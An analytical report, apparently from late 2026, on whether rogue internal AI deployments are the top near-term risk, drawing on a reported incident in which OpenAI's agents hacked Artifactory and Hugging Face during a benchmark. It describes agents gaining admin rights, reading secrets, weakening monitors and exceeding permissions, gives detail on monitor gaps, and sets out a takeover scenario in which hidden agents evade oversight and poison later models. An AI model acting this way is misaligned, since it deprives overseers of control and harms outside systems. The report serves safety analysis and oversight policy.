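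Two-person approval helps if an agent needs new access to the file, but not if the agent can send requests to a copy that is already running or its job already has permission to start more instances. RAND's study explicitly left out such misuse of legitimate interfaces.

In April 2026, according to *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a group reportedly gained unauthorised use of Mythos Preview through access that Anthropic had given to a contractor. No limit on outbound data would have stopped them, because they could use the model without having its weights.

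Limiting an internal deployment's network connections to approved destinations does restrict what it can do to outsiders. The model may be unable to attack another company or move to rented machines. But it could tamper with its own company's research or use up that company's computing capacity without connecting to the internet, which is close to the scenario Greenblatt fears most.

The more useful limits are on starting jobs and using the model service. An operator can cap how many chips or requests each agent gets, end everything an agent started when its run ends, and require a person to approve any job that would outlast the run. These limits need to be on systems that the cluster's administrators can't change, because agents had full administrator rights over one of OpenAI's clusters on July 19. OpenAI applies the same principle to its network boundaries, but its published plans contain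 much less detail about who can start another instance of a model.

Privilege limits will become harder to keep tight as agents do more of the research. Under least privilege, an agent gets only the permissions its task requires. An agent that only edits documents never needs to start a model, but one that runs experiments on new models has to load weights, use many chips and start other agents. Those permissions are nearly the same as the ones it would need for a rogue deployment.

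## How much does monitoring reduce the risk?

Monitoring could reduce the risk a lot, because premise 3 is false wherever somebody would notice an agent's actions in time to stop them. But monitoring only works if people act on what they notice. OpenAI's staff saw signs of trouble in May and June 2026, and the company's agents still broke into Hugging Face in July.

### Three kinds of monitoring

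An operator can monitor its machines and networks, its agents, or its deployments.

*Machine and network monitoring* is ordinary computer security. Software records logins, connections and changes to accounts, and raises an alert when something looks unusual, such as a new administrator account or a machine sending out far more data than normal. An alert can reveal a problem, but staff may need hours to work out what it is and which agent is responsible.

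*Agent monitoring* tracks what a particular agent writes and does. The main example is chain-of-thought monitoring. Agents often write down a plan before acting on it, so agent monitoring can give the earliest warning, and it reveals the most about motive. It covers only the runs the operator has connected to it.

*Deployment monitoring* means keeping a record of every running model and checking that record against what the operator has approved. For each running copy, the operator should be able to say who started it, what job it is for and when it should end. A copy that nobody can account for may be a forgotten experiment or a rogue deployment.

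The last kind bears most directly on the claim, because an unsanctioned copy can look normal in every other way. Suppose an agent with a valid account starts ten helpers without approval, and they spend a week tidying up code. Their logins are legitimate and their reasoning is harmless, and they may not be connected to a monitor anyway, since nobody knows they exist. To discover them, the operator has to compare what is running with what should be running.

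The comparison between chips in use and approved jobs also has to be precise. Suppose a company has 100,000 chips and can match 99% of them to approved jobs. The other 1,000 could hold 76 copies of a model that needs 13 chips per copy, roughly what Kimi K2 would need. Agents that use the company's existing model service don't need their own chips, so the company also has to match requests to known people or jobs.

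OpenAI's records don't seem to have been very good in July, when its clean-up missed a running model from the research model's family for six days.

Monitors of every kind have weaknesses, so an operator shouldn't rely on just one.

### What OpenAI noticed and what it did

OpenAI's technical report gives an unusually full record of what its staff knew and when:

| Date | What OpenAI noticed | What it did |
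|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team saw an agent using the message board, and some forbidden internet access | The leaders who handled the July 5 incident didn't learn how much it mattered |
| June 27 | A security tool raised an alert about agents scanning the network | Staff investigated, then let the test continue |
| July 5 | Monitoring raised an alert after Artifactory had crashed | Staff repaired Artifactory, and tests resumed on July 7 |
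| July 8 to 18 | No alerts on OpenAI's list of key events | The tests continued |
| July 19 | A security tool raised an alert about unusual account activity | Staff investigated and began stopping the tests that evening |

All three alerts came from machine and network monitoring. The first was about a port sweep, in which a program checks which services on a network will answer. Responders traced the sweep to an ExploitGym test and found that agents were using Artifactory both as a message board and as a way to reach other systems. The on-call staff then advised that there was no need to stop the test.

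By then, agents had been administrators of Artifactory for less than a day. They didn't run their own commands on it until June 29, so stopping the test promptly would probably have kept them from doing so. It might not have prevented the Hugging Face attack, which relied on different flaws, but it would have given OpenAI 11 more days to look for those flaws before agents got back onto the internet.

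OpenAI doesn't explain the advice. One plausible reason is that ExploitGym is a hacking test, so the staff expected its agents to do things that look like hacking. If so, they needed another way to tell harmless activity from dangerous activity, such as checking whether the agents were touching anything other than their assigned targets, which didn't include Artifactory.

A team had seen the message board in May, and the responders found it again in June. But OpenAI says that in early July the board's existence and significance were "not apparent" to the leaders in charge of detecting and responding to incidents. The responders' repair was a reasonable response to an ordinary break-in.

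The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* is harsher, saying that the company knew in late May that models were reaching the open internet. Some of its staff certainly knew, but what one team knows doesn't automatically reach the rest of a large company, and that was a big part of the problem.

The main problem in May and June was therefore a failure to act, but from July 8 the company running the agents failed to see what they were doing. The agents first ran a command on a Hugging Face server at 16:07 UTC on July 11, and the alert that exposed the intrusion came almost eight days later, at 12:03 on July 19. Hugging Face had locked the agents out by July 13, so it noticed the attack days before the company did.

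OpenAI already had reasoning monitors that could have covered its hacking tests, but it didn't use them there. It says the monitors covered many of its main training runs and a "significant majority" of its internal use of coding agents.

On July 19 OpenAI was alerted to the problem, but staff took five and a half hours to begin stopping the tests. Much of that day's worst activity inside its network happened during that time. Agents read the stored secrets 2 hours 40 minutes after the alert and gained root a little over an hour later.

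The alert described odd behaviour by some internal accounts and didn't identify the agents behind it, so the responders needed time to work that out. But they could have stopped the tests before investigating. AISI's staff did something similar on July 28, when they stopped every run within an hour of noticing unusual traffic.

### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI's most important change may be that it now expects staff to pause an activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert of the most severe kind is a false alarm. In June, the test continued because nobody saw a strong enough reason to stop it.

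The alerts should also arrive sooner. OpenAI aims to notify security and research staff within 30 minutes after a reasoning monitor detects something concerning. The most severe alerts page someone at any hour, and that person can end the run. If OpenAI met both 30-minute targets, a dangerous run would last about an hour after the monitor detected it. An hour after the July 19 alert, agents had not yet read the secrets.

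OpenAI is also building a system to end tests automatically if nobody answers a page. It eventually aims to shut tests down in severe cases without waiting for a person.

The reasoning monitors now cover much more. OpenAI requires them for all training and testing in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. For models in Astra's class, it also requires them for all other work that involves tools. These rules would have covered the research model in July, which was comparable to Sol in scale, if someone had judged its abilities correctly.

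OpenAI is setting a minimum level of machine and network monitoring across its research systems and adding sensors that look for unusual jobs and attempts to gain privileges. It is also adding automated checks that the alerts go off.

Finally, the company is writing down which behaviour staff must escalate, which teams must respond, and who can stop a run or approve restarting it. These rules address the failures of May and June more directly than a new detection system would.

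### The cost of false alarms

A "pause unless you can rule it out" rule requires a lot of checking if most alerts are false. Suppose monitors read a million runs a day and wrongly flag one harmless run in a thousand, producing about 1,000 false alarms. If each takes half an hour to check, that is 500 hours of work a day, or about 63 people working eight-hour shifts. If ten of the million runs were dangerous and the monitors caught all ten, only about 1% of the alerts would be real. People who see about 100 false alarms for every real one tend to start dismissing alerts.

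OpenAI reduces this problem by reserving the strict rule for the most severe alerts. That makes sense, but it means monitoring depends heavily on ranking the alerts correctly. On June 27, the staff on duty saw a real alert and apparently ranked it too low.

A second model can also save people's time by checking risky actions before they happen. OpenAI's public coding tool offers this as "auto-review", which either blocks a risky action or asks the user about it. In preliminary experiments on records from the July attack, OpenAI found that auto-review would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run tested. Unlike an alert, which can only prevent later actions, this check can stop the risky action itself. It slows the agent down, and it helps only on runs where the operator has switched it on.

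### Would the new monitors have been in time?

OpenAI estimates that its current reasoning monitors would have caught the early activity and paged its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That would have been enough warning even if staff had taken five and a half hours to respond, as they did on July 19.

One reason to believe the estimate is that the agents wrote openly in their reasoning about finding a message board, getting administrator rights and attacking a company unrelated to their task. A monitor wouldn't need to be especially capable to flag this.

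There are also reasons to discount the estimate. OpenAI used its findings from the investigation to make its monitor better at catching the types of behaviour seen in the incident. If the deployed monitors include those improvements, OpenAI was partly testing them on a case they had been adjusted to catch. OpenAI acknowledges that future incidents may look different.

Nobody outside OpenAI has confirmed the estimate either. Wijk and colleagues didn't see the company's report before it came out, and their investigation didn't include checking its claims.

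The estimate also covers only when staff would have received a page, not what they would have done next. On June 27, two weeks before the attack, OpenAI got a warning and kept the test running. The new pause rule makes a repeat less likely, but it is hard to judge until staff have had to pause an expensive run in the middle of the night.

All of this concerns agents in runs that OpenAI had started. The closest thing in OpenAI's plan to a way of handling a copy that nobody approved is a tool for finding and stopping tests across the company by type of job, agent or test. It would have been useful in July, when staff were trying to shut down every run of one benchmark. But it is designed for known kinds of tests, so the operator would still need another way to find a model running where no test should be. The published plan has much more detail about agents and networks than about keeping a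 complete record of running models.

Monitoring probably greatly reduces the risk of a break-in by a sanctioned agent, now that it covers the runs where break-ins have happened. There is less evidence that monitoring would find an unsanctioned copy already running.

### Outsiders inside the companies

The public can't see whether a company's monitors are switched on, and testing its finished models doesn't help. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Apollo, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, says many risks depend on things that only someone inside the company can check, such as whether monitoring covers every deployment and how the company responds to a warning.

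*Embedded assessors* are outsiders who work inside an AI company, ideally with an employee's access. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) recommends that these assessors examine at least three areas: how the company monitors its internal agents, what those agents have permission to do, and whether the models are aligned. It also recommends that the assessments be continuous, with detailed public reports at least every three months.

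Anthropic and OpenAI, the companies at the centre of this year's incidents, have both started something along these lines after promising it in September. On October 15, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving a METR team employee-like access. Boero reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) that the team has six members and that Anthropic can't veto what they publish. However, Anthropic can require them to remove certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

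Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), saying that the evidence could help other AI developers. METR could still state its main conclusions about risk and disclose the removals, but readers can't check most of the reasons for those conclusions. The assessment was about AI speeding up AI research, so a report on monitoring might not lose as much. But details of how a company monitors its agents are also sensitive, because they could help somebody get around the monitors.

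On November 16, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors: Apollo, METR, and the research organisations Goodfire and Transluce. Apollo's work is the closest to the claim. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes placing six people inside OpenAI for four months to find out whether models try to undermine the controls on themselves or their successors. Apollo's questions include whether this happens when OpenAI uses models internally and whether the models' reasoning would reveal it.

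Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a narrower six-week project in which Transluce staff will review how well OpenAI's own alignment tests capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking.

Critics say OpenAI has given assessors less access than it promised. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said in September that they would get "employee-like access". In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, says that the assessors have very narrow scopes and that only two of the four organisations seem able to talk to employees. Apollo's team must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with anyone the company hasn't approved in advance. None of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages.

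OpenAI told NPR that no standards exist yet for this kind of work, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. The first point is fair. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) also acknowledges that there are no standards for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report, and no settled way to pay them. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz takes a reasonable middle position in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026). He is glad that OpenAI voluntarily invited credible organisations and that they are doing valuable work there, but says the programme doesn't meet Altman's pledge.

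The limits on conversations and Slack seem especially unfortunate given what went wrong at OpenAI. The warning signs in May and June were known mainly to the people who had seen them, who presumably mentioned them in their messages. An outsider who could read those messages or talk informally with engineers might have asked why a test that was scanning the network was still running. They would have been less likely to hear about the test if they could only ask approved questions about alignment tests.

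Assessors could also ask a company for its list of running models and compare a sample with what its chips are doing. This wouldn't require publishing anything sensitive, and it would test the kind of monitoring the public knows least about.

The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* describes METR's proposal that companies keep systematic logs of incidents and let outsiders lead or closely review the investigations of the worst ones. METR had already documented 44 cases at the major AI companies in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions.

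METR says outsiders conducting a full investigation should be able to run the models involved, interview staff and search the training data. Its own investigators had much less access at OpenAI.

### What the law requires

Assessors need an invitation from the developer, but laws can require developers to report incidents. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives developers of the most advanced models 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state. From January 1, 2027, New York's RAISE Act will give large developers 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

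California's law covers models that a company uses only internally, and requires large developers to send the state regular summaries of any assessment they make of catastrophic risk from that use. But it defines a critical safety incident narrowly. Losing control of a model counts if it causes death or injury. A model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring counts only if this happens outside a test designed to bring it out and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. A few unsanctioned agents that did no visible harm might not meet either condition.

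Reporting deadlines also start only when the company discovers the incident. OpenAI disclosed the July incident publicly two days after the alert, sooner than either law would require it to report to the state. The delay came before the alert, and a reporting law can shorten that delay only indirectly, by giving companies a reason to monitor better. It could also discourage monitoring, because the deadline never starts if the company doesn't detect the incident.

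The European Union has stronger powers. Since August 2, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine companies up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, The Next Web reported that month. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on December 4 that the Commission plans to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as early as December, after both disclosed that their agents had hacked outside systems.

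Those powers may not cover the cases that matter most here. The Next Web points out that Europe's reporting rules may not apply to the research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack, and some lawyers argue that a research exemption means the law doesn't cover this sort of testing at all. The Commission should have a stronger case with GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells to the public, but Sol accounted for only about 5% of the agents involved.

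## Is this the strongest near-term AI risk?

The claim is probably wrong, at least as worded. Agents running inside an AI company without anyone's knowledge may well be among the worst near-term risks, but they don't need a known software flaw to get started. People who use AI to break into other people's computers are also much more likely to do serious harm by the end of 2028.

### Four criteria

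Premise 6 compares this risk with others, and the result depends on what counts as a strong risk. Four criteria cover most of the disagreement:

- *Likelihood*: the chance that a person or a model makes a serious attempt by the end of 2028.
- *Severity*: how much harm a successful attempt would do.
- *Reversibility*: whether people could stop or undo the harm once they found it.
- *Defences*: how many attempts existing defences would stop.

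Likelihood here means the likelihood of an attempt, whether or not it succeeds. If it meant the likelihood of success, good defences would count twice, once by making success less likely and again under their own heading.

Timing also makes severity hard to judge, because a rogue deployment could start in 2027 and do its worst damage in 2030. It seems fair to count this as near-term if the best chance to prevent it falls within the next two years. Rogue deployments should rank lower if only harm done by the end of 2028 counts.

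### People who attack with AI

Criminals already want to use models for cyberattacks. At a Senate hearing on September 30, 2026, Kurt Gaudette of the industrial security company Dragos described an attack on a water utility in Monterrey, Mexico. *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026) reports that an AI system directed the attacker towards the network that runs the utility's equipment and rapidly tried thousands of passwords. The attempt failed because the utility had changed its default passwords.

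Gaudette said AI is "compressing time and lowering the barrier to entry" for attacks on industrial systems, though he doesn't think it is necessarily inventing new ways to attack them. This is worst for organisations with weak defences, and he told the senators that many small and midsize American utilities lack the staff and money to monitor their networks well.

In its technical report on the July incident, OpenAI predicts that human attackers will deliberately use groups of cooperating agents against companies, in attacks more sophisticated than the one on Hugging Face. It calls this a "credible near-term threat". Such agents can share discoveries and try many approaches at once, without a human team directing each step. OpenAI has some interest in this forecast, since it sells AI and recommends using more of it for defence. But more than 100 companies, including its rivals Anthropic and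 Google, signed a letter warning of a "limited window" to prepare, according to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026).

Cost may hold some attackers back for a while. JFrog estimated that the events at OpenAI took 3 million GPU hours. At $2 an hour, that would cost about $6 million, which a government could easily pay and most criminals could not. But a focused attack should cost much less, because OpenAI's agents spent most of their effort cheating in a test.

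A company can usually recover from a cyberattack by rebuilding its systems and replacing its passwords, but an attack that shuts down a hospital or contaminates a water supply could do permanent harm.

### Biological weapons and stolen weights

A biological weapon made with a model's help is less likely than a cyberattack but could be far worse, because nobody can take back a contagious disease once it is released. Besides the model's advice, the person making it would still need materials and laboratory skill.

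The recent public evidence is more about a lapse in the defences than about any attempt. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on a document from the company, reports that Anthropic found an eleven-month gap in its classifiers, the filters meant to catch dangerous requests. Anthropic then raised its rating of the risk from known kinds of chemical and biological weapons, though no higher than "low". That rating covers only one company's models, so we can't use it to determine how large the risk is worldwide.

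Theft of a model's weights is also very hard to reverse. The thief could remove the safety training, run the model for years and give copies to others. The closest recent case was in April, when a group reportedly used Mythos Preview through a contractor's access, without needing the weights.

Foreign competitors may not need to steal a model's weights. In June, Chris Meserole, head of the industry body Frontier Model Forum, told Congress about "adversarial distillation", or training a new model on the answers of an existing one. He warned that competitors could use it to reproduce much of what an advanced model can do while stripping out its safety protections (New Kerala, 2026). Distillation reduces the incentive to steal weights but leads to some of the same harms.

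The harm from a theft would depend on what the thief does next. The most likely results are more cyberattacks and faster progress for a competitor, so the harm largely overlaps with that of the other risks.

### Sabotage by models with permission

A model can also do harm in its ordinary, approved job, for example by doing safety research badly on purpose or leaving a hidden weakness in code. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic assesses eight pathways for harm from a misaligned model. Only two are rogue deployments, one inside the company and one outside. The other six are forms of sabotage:

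- doing safety research slightly badly across the board
- undermining particular safety projects
- planting backdoors in code for later models to use
- poisoning the training data of later models
- sabotaging research at other AI developers
- sabotaging decisions in major governments.

None of these six requires the model to start a copy of itself.

Minor sabotage has already happened. OpenAI disclosed in October that agents had weakened its safety monitoring while carrying out tasks. Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident* quotes a Reuters report that monitoring systems had been disconnected in some earlier tests of the models, which may have been an earlier sign of this.

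More ambitious sabotage hasn't been seen yet. In June, METR reported that agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or exceeded their permissions to finish the task or appear to have finished it. But outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no agent that had taken egregious action to gain long-term power.

METR also tested how well monitoring would stop a model from trying. One of its researchers spent several weeks inside Anthropic posing as a misbehaving model, and disabled or fooled the existing monitors with modest effort. But the monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also read the researcher's notes. A model has to do much of its planning in writing that monitors can read, so METR concluded that fooling the monitors would be very hard for the models of the time.

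That advantage may not last. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, said at the same Senate hearing that researchers had seen an OpenAI model reason partly in language that people couldn't fully understand. When a senator asked how far away such models were, he said they had already existed for 12 months.

Sabotage is also hard to tell from poor work, especially if people have stopped checking. In the written summary of his *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*, Kokotajlo (2026) quotes the OpenAI researcher Dan Selsam as saying, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore".

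### Rogue deployment without a known flaw

An agent could start unsanctioned copies by exploiting a flaw that nobody else knows of, or by using permissions it already has. Ajeya Cotra, one of METR's investigators at OpenAI, describes the second possibility in Dwarkesh Podcast's *Ajeya Cotra*. She says agents that had taken over enough of a company's systems might start new agents "like any employee would", with monitoring turned off. She and her colleagues think the agents they studied, from July 7 to 13, lacked the permissions to do this, but she says the agents with administrator rights on July 19 potentially had them.

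This risk is at least as serious as the claimed one on all four criteria. Once unapproved agents are running, the harm they do and how easily staff can stop them don't depend on whether they got started through a published flaw, an unpublished one or a valid password. Patching blocks only the first route. The other two also look more likely at a leading AI company, since OpenAI's agents mostly relied on unknown flaws and on credentials they had found or stolen.

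The word "known" narrows the claim. Suppose there is a 20% chance of a serious rogue deployment by the end of 2028, and that a known flaw would be essential in a quarter of such cases. The claimed scenario would then have a 5% chance, and a rogue deployment that didn't depend on a known flaw would have a 15% chance.

Known flaws may matter more as weaker models spread to operators with poor security. But those models would be less dangerous once they were running, and their operators are probably careless about permissions too.

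### How the weights change the ranking

The scores below are rough judgements from 1 to 5, where 5 is worst. Other people could reasonably choose different ones.

| Risk | Likelihood | Severity | Hard to reverse | Weak defences | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The claimed scenario | 2 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 11 |
| Cyberattacks by people | 5 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 13 |
| Biological weapons | 1 | 5 | 5 | 3 | 14 |
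| Theft of weights by people | 2 | 3 | 5 | 2 | 12 |
| Sabotage by permitted models | 4 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 13 |
| Rogue deployment by other routes | 3 | 4 | 3 | 4 | 14 |

The totals are close, so the order changes if one criterion matters more than the rest. These are the totals when one criterion counts three times:

| Risk | Likelihood ×3 | Severity ×3 | Hard to reverse ×3 | Weak defences ×3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
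| The claimed scenario | 15 | 19 | 17 | 15 |
| Cyberattacks by people | **23** | 19 | 17 | 19 |
| Biological weapons | 16 | **24** | **24** | 20 |
| Theft of weights by people | 16 | 18 | 22 | 16 |
| Sabotage by permitted models | 21 | 19 | 19 | 19 |
| Rogue deployment by other routes | 20 | 22 | 20 | **22** |

The claimed scenario doesn't come first in any column. It scores no higher than rogue deployment by other routes on any criterion, so no weighting can put it ahead. To put it first, someone would have to believe that known flaws are a likelier way to start a rogue deployment than all the other routes, and also rank the scenario above the human threats.

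Adding up scores also hides how unequal the harms could be. A 90% chance of an attack that kills 100 people means 90 expected deaths, while a 1% chance of a pandemic that kills a million means 10,000. A ranking by expected deaths depends mostly on the probabilities of the rarest disasters, which people know least about. Someone who ranks risks this way and sees even a small chance of an AI takeover killing everyone will put rogue deployment near the top.

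### Cotra's forecast

Two days after the investigation of the Hugging Face attack came out, Cotra published a forecast close to the claim. Platformer's *The Hugging Face attack was worse than we thought* quotes her as writing that frontier agents would "likely be capable of establishing such a rogue deployment in six months", which would be the end of February 2027. She meant a covert, persistent deployment inside an AI company. Her forecast is about what agents could do, so it could be right even if none of them does it.

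She thinks such a deployment could lead to a takeover. It might start with 100 to 10,000 agents on a small share of the company's chips. They would recruit new models as the company produced them, or tamper with their training data to make them loyal to the group. They would also weaken the security and monitoring tools that might expose them. As the company handed more of its research to AI, the hidden agents would in effect gain control of the company and the development of later models.

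Cotra's argument about motive doesn't require a model that wants to survive or to rule. The July agents had fixed budgets and had to persuade each other to sacrifice runs for experiments. Extra agents with no budget limit would have removed that need, and Cotra thinks that if one agent had found an easy way to start them, it would probably have told the others. The new agents' only job might have been to find better ways to cheat on ExploitGym.

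She also doubts that the July agents' carelessness about being noticed by people is reassuring. On July 19, agents that had just gained administrator rights acted so conspicuously that they set off an alarm. Cotra thinks this was probably because the benchmark's paper had described an automated judge. If it had described human reviewers, the agents might have read the staff's Slack messages for signs of suspicion and kept their activity low. She doesn't think this is obviously harder than what they did.

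Finally, she thinks a busy AI company would be a good place for a rogue group to hide. She and her colleagues used GPT-5.6 Sol to read transcripts. A rogue group could interfere with a model used this way, and investigators might mistake the resulting errors for ordinary sloppiness.

Cotra expects that setting up a lasting rogue deployment will be possible within six months unless security improves dramatically. The difficulty depends on the company's security, which she says she doesn't have the expertise or inside knowledge to judge fully. OpenAI has since made large changes, but one of its agents still got past its isolation in September. METR's earlier expectation that rogue deployments would become more robust supports her forecast, but only weakly, because Cotra works at METR.

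### Replies to the forecast

Dwarkesh Patel, who interviewed her, isn't sure the agents need another six months. He points to Hugging Face's finding that the attackers had built a "self-respawning fleet" across 11 machines, which would have survived some attempts to delete it. Platformer quotes him arguing that agents with that ability could have done the same at OpenAI after July 12. He doubts they did, because he thinks the consequences would be obvious by now.

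Neither part of this argument is very convincing. The programs on Hugging Face's machines carried out commands from agents running elsewhere, which takes far fewer resources than running a model. If the agents had started a covert deployment, its consequences might not be obvious.

A stronger objection is that takeover gets much less certain after the first step. Hidden agents on a company's computers could steal data or corrupt research, but people would have to hand them much more before they could seize power outside the company. Kokotajlo, who used to forecast AI progress at OpenAI, gives about a 50% chance that AI companies fully automate their research by the end of 2028. Patel thinks this automation might not start until the 2030s. So even if Cotra is right about the foothold, most of the harm she fears would probably come after the two-year period.

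Kokotajlo would answer that people still have a good chance of noticing an attack like July's in the years before full automation. He warned the senators that if something similar happened in a year or two, "we may not notice until it is too late". He gave three reasons: models increasingly recognise when they are being tested, their reasoning is becoming harder to monitor, and they are getting better at hacking and so at hiding the evidence.

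Disconnecting dangerous models from the internet would do little about deployments inside a company, which worry Cotra most.

The forecast will be hard to check. If nobody has found a rogue deployment by March 2027, that could mean agents still can't build a covert one, that they can but haven't tried, or that they have built one and nobody has noticed. Having outsiders safely test whether a model could build a covert deployment would be more informative than waiting.

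### Was the July incident important?

Some people think the subject gets too much attention because of one dramatic case. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, told the Associated Press that people have carried out cyberattacks for as long as the internet has existed, and that the skills that make models good at attacking also make them useful for defence. He also said that stories about dangerous models help OpenAI raise money, because investors take them as evidence that the models are powerful. ABC News published his comments in *OpenAI says rogue AI models broke free from human control* (2026), two days after OpenAI disclosed the attack.

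His point about defence is right, but it applies better to attacks by outsiders than to a model inside its operator's systems. His point about money looked stronger in July than it does now. In the Astral Codex Ten post, Scott Alexander argues that a company wouldn't invent an incident that made it pause training. OpenAI has also faced lawsuits and a Senate investigation since then, which is a lot of trouble to accept for publicity.

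The low damage is another reason for doubt. The economist Tyler Cowen finds it reassuring, but Alexander compares this to deciding that cancer isn't serious because its first symptom is a mild cough. He argues that the first case shows the danger is real, and that people already know from experience how harmful hacking can be.

This seems mostly right, although repeated mild cases should count for something. 80,000 Hours' *'Warning shots' for AI* mentions later reports of agents attacking a gym booking website and an Australian government healthcare site, again without significant damage. If agents keep breaking into systems mainly to get help with a task, most of their attacks may stay fairly harmless. But that depends on which systems they break into. An agent that crashed a hospital's system while looking for a test answer would do as much harm as one that crashed it on purpose.

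*What Makes a Warning Shot?* argues instead that nothing about the summer's incidents was particularly new and that many warnings had come in the previous nine months. If so, the July incidents should have changed people's estimates of the risk less than they did, mainly because those estimates should already have been higher.

An unsanctioned copy of a model can do harm whether or not "rogue" accurately describes the model that started it. Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (2026) objects to the word, much as Melanie Mitchell did, which is a fair complaint about headlines.

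### Who ranks it first?

80,000 Hours, which gives career advice to people who want to work on major global problems, has ranked loss of control to AI systems as the world's most pressing problem since 2016. It thinks this could cause a global catastrophe in the next one to ten years. Its ranking covers every way of losing control, over a much longer period than the near term the claim is about.

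Greenblatt's ranking for Redwood Research is closer, since it puts rogue internal deployments first, but it compares them only with other threats from misaligned models. Cotra makes a similar comparison, calling internal deployments the most likely to spiral into a full takeover. None of the three includes known software flaws in the risk they put first.

Anthropic rates misuse and misalignment on the same scale, but the scale is too coarse to rank them. In August it raised its rating for "misalignment in high-stakes settings", which includes rogue deployments, from "very low" to "low". Its rating for automated AI research stayed at "low", and its rating for known kinds of chemical and biological weapons is no higher. Anthropic is judging its own models here. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, found the August document moderately reassuring, assuming Anthropic hadn't left out the worst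 without saying so.

OpenAI's lessons from July cover both its own agents and human attackers who might imitate them, but don't rank the two dangers. Both may require much of the same work. Center for AI Safety's *AISN #78* predicts that, by default, AI capabilities will improve faster than model security, and Verma's *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* (2026) argues that the ability to detect loss of control has also lagged behind. Better security would help against thieves as well as models, but a list of approved models and running copies would do little to protect a water utility from criminals.

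### Are "known" and "unmonitored" too narrow?

The claim is limited to known software flaws, which excludes most of what OpenAI's agents did. To prevent a repeat of July 19 alone, an operator would have to deal with a published flaw, a leftover key and the unknown flaw that had exposed the key, and the claim covers only the published flaw.

The word "unmonitored" in the question is a less obvious problem. OpenAI's staff were monitoring the agents in the ordinary sense when they investigated the June 27 alert and let the test continue, and the monitoring made no difference.

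The claim assumes that oversight is already missing, but a capable model might also start out monitored and then disable the monitoring itself. In Cotra's account, agents do this after they gain a foothold. On July 19, OpenAI's agents read credentials for the company's monitoring sensors, apparently without using them.

A better version of the claim is that a capable model starts agents nobody has approved and nobody stops them in time. This version includes unknown flaws, leftover keys, excessive permissions and ignored alarms. It is much more likely to come true, and it would belong near the top of any list that heavily weights severity or weak defences. Even so, it wouldn't clearly be more likely than cyberattacks by people or more severe than biological weapons.

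The broader version is a less useful guide to action, though. A company can count its unpatched flaws and set a deadline for fixing them, but to reduce the broader risk, it also has to know which of its agents could start another agent and who would notice if they did.
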